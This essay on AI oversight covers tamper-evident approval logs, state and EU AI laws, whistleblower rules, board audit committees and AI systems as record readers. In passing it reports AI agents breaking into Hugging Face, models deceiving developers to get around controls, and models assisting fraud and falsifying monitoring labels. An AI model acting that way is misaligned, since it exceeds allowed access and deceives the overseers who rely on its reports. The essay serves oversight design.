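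If a regulator later demands the browsing sign-off, the company can hand over that record and its short proof without revealing the other records. The company should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who sees the hash of a short, predictable record could guess its contents by hashing likely texts, such as "approved" and "refused", until one matches.

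### Entries that are false or missing

A hash protects a false entry as well as a true one, so a director still has to talk to the reviewers or have someone rerun a test. But deposited roots make it harder to invent an approval later. A manager who adds one after a director starts asking questions can't put it into last month's root. The director will see that the company logged the approval only after it released the product, whatever date the manager typed into the entry.

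Hashing can't reveal a decision that nobody entered in the log, such as the one to test GPT-4 in India. Certificate Transparency deals with omissions by making unlogged certificates useless in major browsers. Chrome is developing a stricter version, in which the certificate itself is a proof that it appears in a Merkle tree. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that an authority therefore can't issue a certificate without logging it. Google is testing this version on real internet traffic and plans to start introducing public certificates of this kind in early 2027, with help from organisations that already run logs. It plans to introduce a new list of trusted authorities in the third quarter of that year.

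An AI company could build a similar check into the software that releases its models. Before a model starts to serve users, the release system would:

1. hash the model files, instructions and safeguard settings that are about to run
2. look for an approval with the same hash that covers the intended use
3. check the proof for that approval against a root that an outsider holds
4. start the model, or refuse and record the attempt

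Ojewale and colleagues suggest a rule of this kind, under which high-risk systems need an approval entry before deployment. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to the tools that AI models use. Its software rejects tool descriptions with invalid signatures and logs the ones it accepts, but its procedure does not log rejections. An overseer of AI releases would want rejections logged too, because a director should hear about it if a team tries three times to launch an unapproved model.

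Exact matching would also stop harmless changes. If an engineer corrected a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions, the hash would change and the system would block the release. The company would need a quick way to approve such changes, or staff would soon look for ways around the system.

Emergencies need a separate procedure. Returning to an older version would usually be easy, because the log already contains its approval. But a company may urgently need to release a repair that nobody has fully reviewed. The system could allow this if two named people gave a written reason and the permission expired after, say, 48 hours. It would log the override and alert the overseer immediately. An occasional override would be reassuring, because it would show that people use the procedure, but ten a month would suggest that the company was treating ordinary deadlines as emergencies.

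This check would be weaker than the one for certificates, because browser makers are mostly independent of the authorities they police, whereas an AI developer would run both the log and the release system. An administrator could switch the check off or run the model on other machines. The check would have to cover partners' servers, as the India test shows, and internal experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A cloud provider could enforce it from outside, though some cloud providers are also investors in the AI companies. Without such enforcement, an auditor would need to compare the log regularly with a list of what is running.

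### Prototypes and their costs

Since 2025 researchers have proposed or built several logs for AI. *Atlas* (2025) uses Merkle trees to record signed information about models and datasets as companies transform them, and links the trees from successive stages. Ojewale and colleagues released a small open-source proof-of-concept program that combines automatic records of training and testing with approvals that people type in. Its log is a simple hash chain.

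Hash-chained logging takes little computing time. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured tens of microseconds per event. At 50 microseconds each, a million entries would take 50 seconds. The software also detected every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials that covered changed, reordered, inserted and deleted entries. Nakrani notes that the design implies this result, so the trials mainly show that the program works as intended.

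The larger burden is on people's time, because somebody has to write down the objections, answer them and read the alerts. A permanent record can also make reviewers more cautious about what they write. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns that signatures can expose people to coercion, and allows pseudonyms for that reason. Pseudonyms would make it harder for a director to question a reviewer, so it may be better to put names in the confidential record and deposit only its root.

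It is less clear whether such logs improve decisions. Ojewale and colleagues did not test whether people behave differently when an audit trail exists, and leave that to future field experiments. The Symantec case shows that outsiders can use a log to correct a company's account, but Google had skilled engineers, a strong interest in the answer and the power to make Symantec respond.

### Rules for drug and securities records

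Drug companies and stockbrokers have kept audit trails for decades, mostly without using Merkle trees. The FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records, known as Part 11, requires a secure, time-stamped trail of users' entries, changes and deletions. Changes must not hide earlier entries, and FDA inspectors can review and copy the trail. A signed electronic record must also show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval. An AI company could adopt this last requirement now, which would make it harder for a manager to report that the panel had approved a model when it had only reviewed it.

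The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 long required brokers who kept electronic records to store them in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023, brokers have been able to use a system that instead logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and can recreate the original. A designated executive or outside firm must also commit to supplying the records when regulators ask.

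Neither rule requires a company to deposit a hash with an outsider. An administrator who could rewrite both a record and its audit trail might leave an inspector no independent evidence of the change, so the rules rely more on internal controls and the threat of penalties. But the rules do give regulators a legal right to the records. A regulator who holds just a Merkle root can check a record only if the company chooses to hand it over.

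## What AI laws let regulators see

An AI company that keeps a complete approval log can still refuse to share it unless a law or contract requires it to. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Such laws could give officials a summary of the company's risk assessments, the documents behind it, access to the model itself, or a chance to question the people who tested it. The state laws mostly provide summaries, while EU officials can demand documents and test models.

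| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since January | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August |
| What officials get routinely | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | The same | A full report on each model, from companies that signed the code of practice |
| Who can demand more, and why | Nobody under the act itself | Nobody yet, but a state office can add reporting rules | The European Commission, to check compliance or investigate serious risks |
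| How fast | 15 days for a critical incident | 72 hours for a critical incident | Model report due around release; other deadlines set in each request |
| Access to the model | No | No | Yes |
| Express right to question staff | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

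### California's summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and how they review the results before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, which they can do in a system card.

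Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Late changes to the bill took these assessments out of public view and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

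SB 53 doesn't let the office ask for the assessment behind a summary. A company that cuts trade secrets or security details from a published document must keep the uncut information for five years, but the act gives no official an express right to read it. The act also doesn't require companies to keep test results or objections that never went into a published document, so after five years a state investigator might find the full text of a system card but none of the notes used to write it.

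The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This should make managers more careful when they write a summary, but the state would usually need the underlying assessment to tell that a summary was misleading. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and he can use his general powers to investigate, as Rob Bonta did when he subpoenaed OpenAI.

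A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materializes. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. A lawyer could perhaps argue that the deception provision applied, since OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, not deception. But regulators shouldn't have to rely on that argument to learn of a break-in at another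 company.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law's general approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and publish evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators then don't have to write technical rules that might be out of date within months. But under SB 53, California has far more power to receive claims than to check them. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

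### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes a version that required large developers to keep documentation of their safety protocols for five years, make uncut copies available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and have an outside auditor check the protocols every year.

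Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version in March 2026 that resembles California's law and omits both the audit and the right to uncut copies. Companies must still keep for five years whatever they cut from published documents, but the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* doesn't explicitly let officials demand it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

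The new version still gives officials some advantages over California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, administers the act. A company must agree with this office on a schedule for sending risk summaries and can't choose its own. It must report a critical incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. It must also name three people to receive officials' questions, although the act sets no deadline for answering them.

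New York State Legislature's *S. 8828* has the most promising provision. It lets the office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so the office might be able to require companies to submit their sign-offs, objections and conditions. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the US law firm DWT, contrasts this broad power with California's law, which gives its agency no such authority. It also warns that the federal government may challenge both laws, so New York could lose the power before writing any rules.

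Illinois instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, under a law signed in July 2026. No other state requires this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could read approval records that state officials never see, but the audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a vague framework will make the audit easier to pass.

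California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. The other sets up a register of auditors from 2029, with rules on their independence.

### The EU's right to documents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including their test methods and results, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are broadly the large-scale dangers that American legislators call catastrophic.

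A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must give the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model in the EU, or up to 15 working days later if they have already sent an interim version. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. Companies can cut text from the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, so officials should see much of what the public doesn't.

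For each relevant test, the company's report also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of what the testers asked and how the model responded, and the AI Office can request more. If a model fails a safety test in 9 of 200 trials, five random examples have about a 21% chance of including a failure, while 50 have about a 93% chance. The first five mainly help officials understand what the test was like. To check a reported failure rate, they would need many more, or preferably all 200.

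Signatories also keep detailed descriptions of their tests and protections for at least ten years after release. They keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show them to the AI Office. This is closer to an approval record than anything the state laws require, but the code doesn't require a single file with every reviewer's name and objections.

Article 91 of the act also lets the Commission formally request the technical documentation or any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. An official who doubted a model report could use this power to ask for the review panel's sign-off. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the company's programming interface or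 to the source code. It can eventually order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, including for refusing a request or giving a misleading answer. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times California's penalty for one violation. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

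The documents still come from the company, and officials have to know what to ask for. Neither article expressly lets them interview the engineers who ran the tests. The act also mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market, so it might not cover a research prototype that nobody intends to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, so its law, though weaker, could give regulators information about such a prototype that the EU act would not.

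### Staff who report dangers

A regulator with no right to question employees can still hear from those who come forward. SB 53 protects staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The company may not use a contract to silence them. Employees can report a danger even if the company hasn't broken any rule, which matters because the field has few binding rules.

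This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in its passage, and Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. However, an engineer on a product team has less protection than a safety researcher for reporting something dangerous but legal.

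Interviews at Boeing suggested that retaliation can be as subtle as a missed raise. SB 53 helps employees challenge retaliation in court. An employee who sues has to show that their warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Judges can also block a punishment while the case continues. When deciding whether to do so, they must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

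Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that anyone accused in a report doesn't receive it. Directors therefore see employees' own reports, which SB 53 doesn't give the state. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter should receive them too, because the company's agreements with two attorneys general entitle him to the information its directors regularly get. Reports shared quarterly could still reach directors too late, though. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board in late May, and the break-in followed in July.

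Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former employees, but they need reasonable grounds to believe a company has broken the law. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. New York's final RAISE Act omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois rules start in January 2027.

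### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so it matters which document the developer designates as that framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. Its older *Preparedness Framework*, which describes the review panel and the approval of releases, stayed in place as a separate company policy.

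Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's legal framework a "watered-down version" of its older *Preparedness Framework*. In the older policy, OpenAI promises to work with outside testers, while the legal framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The older policy also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, whereas the legal framework mainly covers released models and includes internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around human oversight. The legal framework also omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of danger.

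The most important difference for approval records is the role of the Safety Advisory Group. The *Preparedness Framework* makes the group responsible for judging thresholds and protections. Under the legal framework, OpenAI's written justification for accepting the remaining risk draws on the group's recommendations and outside experts only "as available and appropriate". OpenAI could therefore argue that it had followed the legal framework even if executives released a model without hearing from the group. The legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on release decisions, but it isn't clear that this makes the appendix enforceable.

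OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. This is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, because a company that could be fined for breaking any of its internal rules would have good reason to write fewer or vaguer ones. The new document is also broader in some ways. It adds harmful manipulation as a risk category, and OpenAI promises to check at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

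The critics' point about penalties is strong but not conclusive. OpenAI might still break SB 53's ban on misleading statements if it advertised the *Preparedness Framework* and then ignored it, though that would be harder to prove than a broken promise in the designated framework. An Illinois auditor in 2028 may also be limited to the designated framework, and could report full compliance without checking whether the review panel had approved anything.

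Under the legal framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, because that company is the official provider of OpenAI's most powerful models there. Their role has had little public attention. Material changes to the framework go to them and to the Safety and Security Committee. The framework doesn't list the test results or sign-offs that the directors receive, so they may depend on their American colleagues' summaries even more than Kolter does.

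### Early access to models in Washington

The US federal government has focused on the models themselves. An executive order at the start of June 2026, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* identifies as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary arrangement. Under it, companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, Lawfare reported in October 2026. Lawfare also reported that officials had used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so companies may not feel entirely free to refuse.

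Government testers with early access to a model may find a dangerous ability that the company missed. But the order doesn't give them the approval records. Testing the model wouldn't show them whether a reviewer had objected to the release, or whether the company later released a different version from the one they tested.

### Nuclear inspectors at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had much fuller access to the companies it regulates. Since the late 1970s it has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. They have offices on site but are government employees, unlike the Boeing engineers who do certification work for the FAA. An NRC rule gave them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and safety checks. Plant staff also weren't allowed to warn each other that an inspector was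 coming.

Inspectors had this access at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor. In August 2001 the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to check the lid nozzles for cracks, and wanted high-risk plants to do so by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, preferred to wait until it refuelled the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

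In March, workers repairing the nozzles found a hole about the size of a pineapple. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and dissolved more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its coolant.

There had been signs of corrosion for years. Rust and boric acid clogged air filters inside the reactor building, until workers had to change them every day or two. A photograph taken during refuelling in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. A 2004 investigation by the US Government Accountability Office found that the NRC's resident inspectors had known about the deposits and the clogged filters. They didn't realise that these could mean serious corrosion, so they didn't fully pass the information on to colleagues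 who might have recognised the danger.

The NRC had staff working beside the reactor, but officials at headquarters relied partly on FirstEnergy's written account of its earlier inspections when they decided how long the plant could run. That account was false. In 2006 the company acknowledged that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

The inspectors at Davis-Besse were on site, so they got some of the right clues without having to ask, but nobody put the clues together. An inspector needed either training in corrosion or a habit of describing odd findings to a specialist. Headquarters also needed to ask the inspectors whether FirstEnergy's account matched what they had seen.

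An inspector at an AI company would face difficulties that one at a nuclear plant does not. A plant stays in one place and changes slowly, while a developer can start a new model on rented computers in another country within hours. Being in the office would be of little use without access to internal messages, test results and a list of running models. An inspector with all of these could have heard about the message board at OpenAI in May 2026, but might have dismissed it as a curiosity, just as a resident inspector at a nuclear plant might dismiss a dirty filter.

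In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to speed up independent oversight of AI companies (*Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). One proposal would require companies to let independent third parties work inside them to verify their safety frameworks and assess their test results, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November. METR's staff already have desks at Anthropic under a voluntary commitment by the company, whereas a nuclear plant cannot dismiss its inspectors.

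## A workable arrangement, its costs and the objections to it

An AI company can open its approval records to its own directors without waiting for a law. Suppose a developer makes 200 sign-offs a year. Twenty cover high-risk releases, such as a new top model or an agent that can spend money, and the rest cover smaller changes. The board's safety committee has three outside directors, who can each spare about two days a month. They can't read every record, but if management chooses which ones they read, they still depend on management.

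### The committee's rights

For each sign-off, the company sends the committee a one-page summary. It gives the model version, the panel's decision and conditions in the panel's own words, the most serious objection and management's reply. Each test score links to a dated report, because scores can change quickly. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the reported hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The figure for Astra's predecessor fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. The lower figures may well be right, but a director who had seen both versions of the post would need the test reports to learn what had changed.

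Committee members and their staff can open any record behind a summary without asking management or giving a reason. They use the same system as the reviewers, so no executive has to put a file together for them.

Directors won't look for an objection they have never heard of, so the approval software notifies the committee whenever a reviewer formally disagrees with a decision or an executive releases something without the panel's approval. Management gets the notice at the same time.

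Every quarter the directors meet several reviewers with no executives in the room. The committee's staff pick the reviewers at random, so that an invitation doesn't mark anyone as a complainer. The directors ask each reviewer whether the company is using anything the panel never approved, a question that might have brought the India test to light.

The company needs the committee's consent to dismiss the head of review, as JPMorgan now does for its chief risk officer. The rule should also cover a pay cut or a transfer, since a company can punish people without firing them.

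Finally, the committee hires three people of its own, for instance an auditor, a security engineer and someone who has run model tests. It sets their pay, and they do no other work for the company. The board writes all these rights into the company's bylaws, and nobody can weaken them unless the committee agrees.

### What a random sample can find

The staff can read only some of the 200 records closely. Suppose that *K* of *N* records are defective, perhaps because the tests covered the wrong version of the model. The chance that a random sample of *n* records includes at least one of them is

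P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 4 defective records and a sample of 30, this works out as

P = 1 − (170 × 169 × 168 × 167) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.48

The fraction is the chance that the sample misses all four defective records. The sample leaves out 170 of the 200 records, so the first defective record has a 170 in 200 chance of being left out. If it is, the second has a 169 in 199 chance, and so on.

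| Defective records out of 200 | Chance that a sample of 30 includes one | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.81 | Over 0.99 |

A sample of a few dozen records will probably reveal a step that reviewers routinely skip, but it is likely to miss a single bad decision. If the company wrongly approves one dangerous model, a sample of 30 from the 200 records has an 85% chance of missing that approval. The staff should therefore read all 20 high-risk records and sample from the other 180. If four of those 180 are defective, a sample of 30 has a 52% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has a 96% chance.

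Finding no defects in a sample of 30 records is weak reassurance. Even if 17 of the 200 records were defective, about one sample in 18 would contain none of them. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every defect. If four records are defective and the reader recognises only half of the defects, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 drops from 0.48 to 0.27.

The staff should draw the sample from a list of what the company is running, so that it can include releases missing from the approval log. They should draw it after the reviewers have finished, so that nobody knows in advance which files will get a second look.

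### Time and money

The time each task takes is a guess, but a rough budget shows whether three people could do the work.

| Task | Assumption | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Read every high-risk record | 20 records, two readers, three days each | 120 |
| Read a random sample of the rest | 30 records, one day each | 30 |
| Follow up overrides and dissents | 25 notices, one day each | 25 |
| Compare the log with what is running | Two days a month | 24 |
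| Prepare and follow up private meetings | Ten days a quarter | 40 |
| Total | | 239 |

Three people working 220 days a year provide 660 working days. A sample of 100 would take only 70 more days than a sample of 30, so the committee should choose the larger one. The staff would still have about half their time for rerunning doubtful tests, following up on questions and dealing with incidents. If each staff member cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $1.5 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic expects to spend annually on embedded evaluators.

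Delay could be a bigger drawback than the expense of salaries. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how little time there can be. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on Friday 13 November. OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. Before the release, SecureBio found that an early variant with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

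A committee that received only the final report would have had four days to read it, including a weekend. If its staff had received the preliminary findings when OpenAI did, they would have had 18 days and could have checked the repair. So the committee's staff should read high-risk records while the reviewers are still working on them. This need not delay the release unless the staff find a problem.

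### Proposals for auditors and board committees

Several researchers have proposed parts of this arrangement. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI companies should copy the internal auditors that banks and most listed companies already have. These auditors would check how well the company manages risk, report directly to the board and hear from whistleblowers. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The link doesn't prove that auditors caused the improvement, since well-run companies may be more willing to pay for them. Schuett also found no earlier investigation of how internal audit would work at a frontier AI developer, and warns that senior managers can capture the auditors.

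*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) favours a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees know the systems and can see secret material safely, while outsiders add skills and credibility. Auditors hired from a safety team may have to check controls they recently helped to design, so they need to wait a while before auditing those controls. The committee's three employees could work under such a chief auditor, as long as the committee decided the chief auditor's pay and dismissal.

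Ordinary audits are too slow to stop a release. Gomez and colleagues say that annual reviews are the usual standard for high-risk areas and that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a company could release three models between audits. Even the "rapid" reviews they describe take six to eight weeks, about twice as long as SecureBio had. Audits are better suited to checking whether the whole approval process works, while the committee's staff read individual records.

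The EU's code of practice gives companies a reason to start. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking how they manage systemic risk and to have the results reported to the board or a similar body. They can use internal auditors, outsiders or both.

Gomez and colleagues draw on a proposal by Aidan Homewood and others for independent audits, in which outsiders review whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks. Illinois will require such an audit from 2028. An outside auditor depends less on the company's managers than an employee does, but usually knows less about how its staff really work.

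Law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that state corporate law should require AI startups to set up a board committee on AI safety. The committee would consist of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety, and would recommend a compliance framework and require periodic audits. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of public companies. They admit that it would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the cost.

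Expert directors would need less help to understand a test report than OpenAI's directors did in 2022. But finding three for every startup would be hard, since many of the best candidates work for AI companies or have friends who do. The proposal is also mostly about who sits on the committee, with little about which records members can open. A law that required a committee without giving it records and staff could leave its experts dependent on whatever management sends the board, as Zico Kolter largely is at OpenAI.

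### Overload and interference

A right to open 200 files could give part-time directors more than they can read. Bank examiners at JPMorgan overlooked reports that could have warned them about the London Whale, so more access doesn't always improve oversight. Under this arrangement, however, the staff do most of the reading and the directors open perhaps ten files a year. If the software sends so many notices that nobody follows them up, the committee can narrow the rules for sending them. Full-time examiners are an imperfect comparison for part-time directors with a small staff, so the committee should review its workload after a year.

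Directors who know the details may also start to run the company. A director who has read about a faulty safeguard will be tempted to tell the engineers how to fix it. This would confuse the engineers about whom they work for. It would also damage oversight, because a director who helped design a safeguard is a poor judge of whether it works.

The best protection is a clear limit on what directors can do with what they read. They can ask questions, demand more evidence or delay a release, but they can't assign work to engineers or choose the repair. If a model needs a block on payments, the committee can refuse to release it until the block works, but management decides how to design the block. The limit will sometimes be unclear, since refusing every design except one amounts to choosing it. Kolter says OpenAI's committee has often asked for more data and met no resistance, so a committee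 can apparently press for evidence without taking over management's work.

### What reviewers will write

Reviewers may write less frankly once they know directors will read their comments. A tester who would tell a colleague that a model "feels wrong" may leave this out of a permanent file or discuss it only by phone. The committee would then get a record missing its most useful parts.

The company can reduce this risk by keeping rough notes and private chats out of the record. Reviewers submit a final comment on a form, where they must either state an objection or write that they have none. Anyone unwilling to put a doubt in writing can raise it at a private meeting. Access may even make some people more candid. At Boeing, employees feared the managers who controlled their pay, and a reviewer with the same fear might welcome a committee that can protect the head of review.

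It is hard to know which effect would be larger without the field experiments that Ojewale and colleagues left for later. A company could run a simple one by giving the committee access to the records of only half its product teams at first and comparing how many objections reviewers file in each half. It should also have someone judge how serious the objections are, because reviewers could respond by filing many trivial ones.

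### Lawsuits and leaks

A company's lawyers may not want the company to keep an organized file of objections that somebody could use against it in court. After an accident, a jury that saw the words "do not release without a block on payments" might give little weight to management's reasons for going ahead.

This is a real drawback, but keeping directors away from the file wouldn't remove it. Investigators can obtain emails as well as formal records, as they did at JPMorgan. If a reviewer has objected anywhere in writing, the company is probably better off with a reasoned reply beside the objection than with no reply.

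Directors may also worry about their own liability, since they can no longer rely on a summary once they know it is wrong. But shareholders would generally have to prove bad faith, so a director who finds a problem and acts on it is in a strong position, and the risk is greatest for one who reads a warning and does nothing.

Legal advice needs separate treatment. US courts generally let companies withhold confidential legal advice in lawsuits, a protection called privilege. A test result isn't privileged just because a lawyer received a copy. If the legal department exempts a model from review, the approval record can include the lawyer's name, the date and the scope of the exemption, while the advice stays in a restricted file. Directors can normally read their own company's legal advice without losing privilege. OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit, so lawyers for the nonprofit and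 the company would need to agree in advance how to share the advice. A regulator's access would need similar rules.

Some records are dangerous in themselves, such as the details of a test on biological weapons or an account of how to defeat a safeguard. Gomez and colleagues sort what auditors may need into four groups, from least to most sensitive: organisation charts and policies, descriptions of procedures, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as test results and the model itself. The committee seldom needs the most dangerous details to learn whether reviewers approved a release.

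When it does, a staff member can read them on a monitored computer at the company, for a limited time and without making copies. OpenAI has already given outsiders similarly restricted access. It let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, inspect the internal reasoning of two models, but limited how long and how fast the researchers could do so. Anthropic lets at least 200 employees read its full risk reports, so adding six careful readers would add little to the risk of a leak. If management still withholds something, it should have to tell the committee what and why.

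### AI systems as readers

An AI system could read all 200 records overnight, which would make sampling unnecessary if its judgement were good enough, but recent tests of how well models judge research are discouraging.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable's result could be mostly luck. Fable scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

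The comparison makes the humans look somewhat better than they are. Before the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, their estimated agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% for judgements they had discussed and felt strongly about, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. A single person reading quickly may therefore be little better than the models, which is a good reason to have two people read and discuss each high-risk record.

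Other tests found similar weaknesses. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,099 proposals for machine-learning research and found that they accepted unsound proposals 74% of the time on average. When told to be stricter, the models rejected most of the sound proposals too. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the setup of such a test can produce very different verdicts. An executive who controlled the instructions could therefore influence what an AI reader told the committee, perhaps without meaning to.

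In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at designing experiments, so models aren't poor at every kind of research judgement. Checking approval records also differs from judging proposals. An AI system doesn't need good taste in research to notice that the tests covered the 2 March version but the company shipped the 20 March version, or that "approved" in a summary was "reviewed" in the minutes. It should be much better at comparing records like these than at judging proposals, though general ability doesn't guarantee reliable office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

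The committee could reasonably have an AI system compare every summary with its record and list the mismatches. The staff would still judge whether an objection was serious and read their random sample, including records in which the system had found nothing. They could also estimate how far to trust the system by planting faults in copies of old records and counting how many it missed.

The developer's own model is the most convenient reader of the records, but it has the worst conflict of interest. The company trained it, writes its instructions and can replace it, so relying on it would give management a new way to filter what directors learn. The model might also be reading the case for releasing itself or its successor. A model can also misbehave without anyone at the company interfering. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents case studies in which models from several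 developers assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

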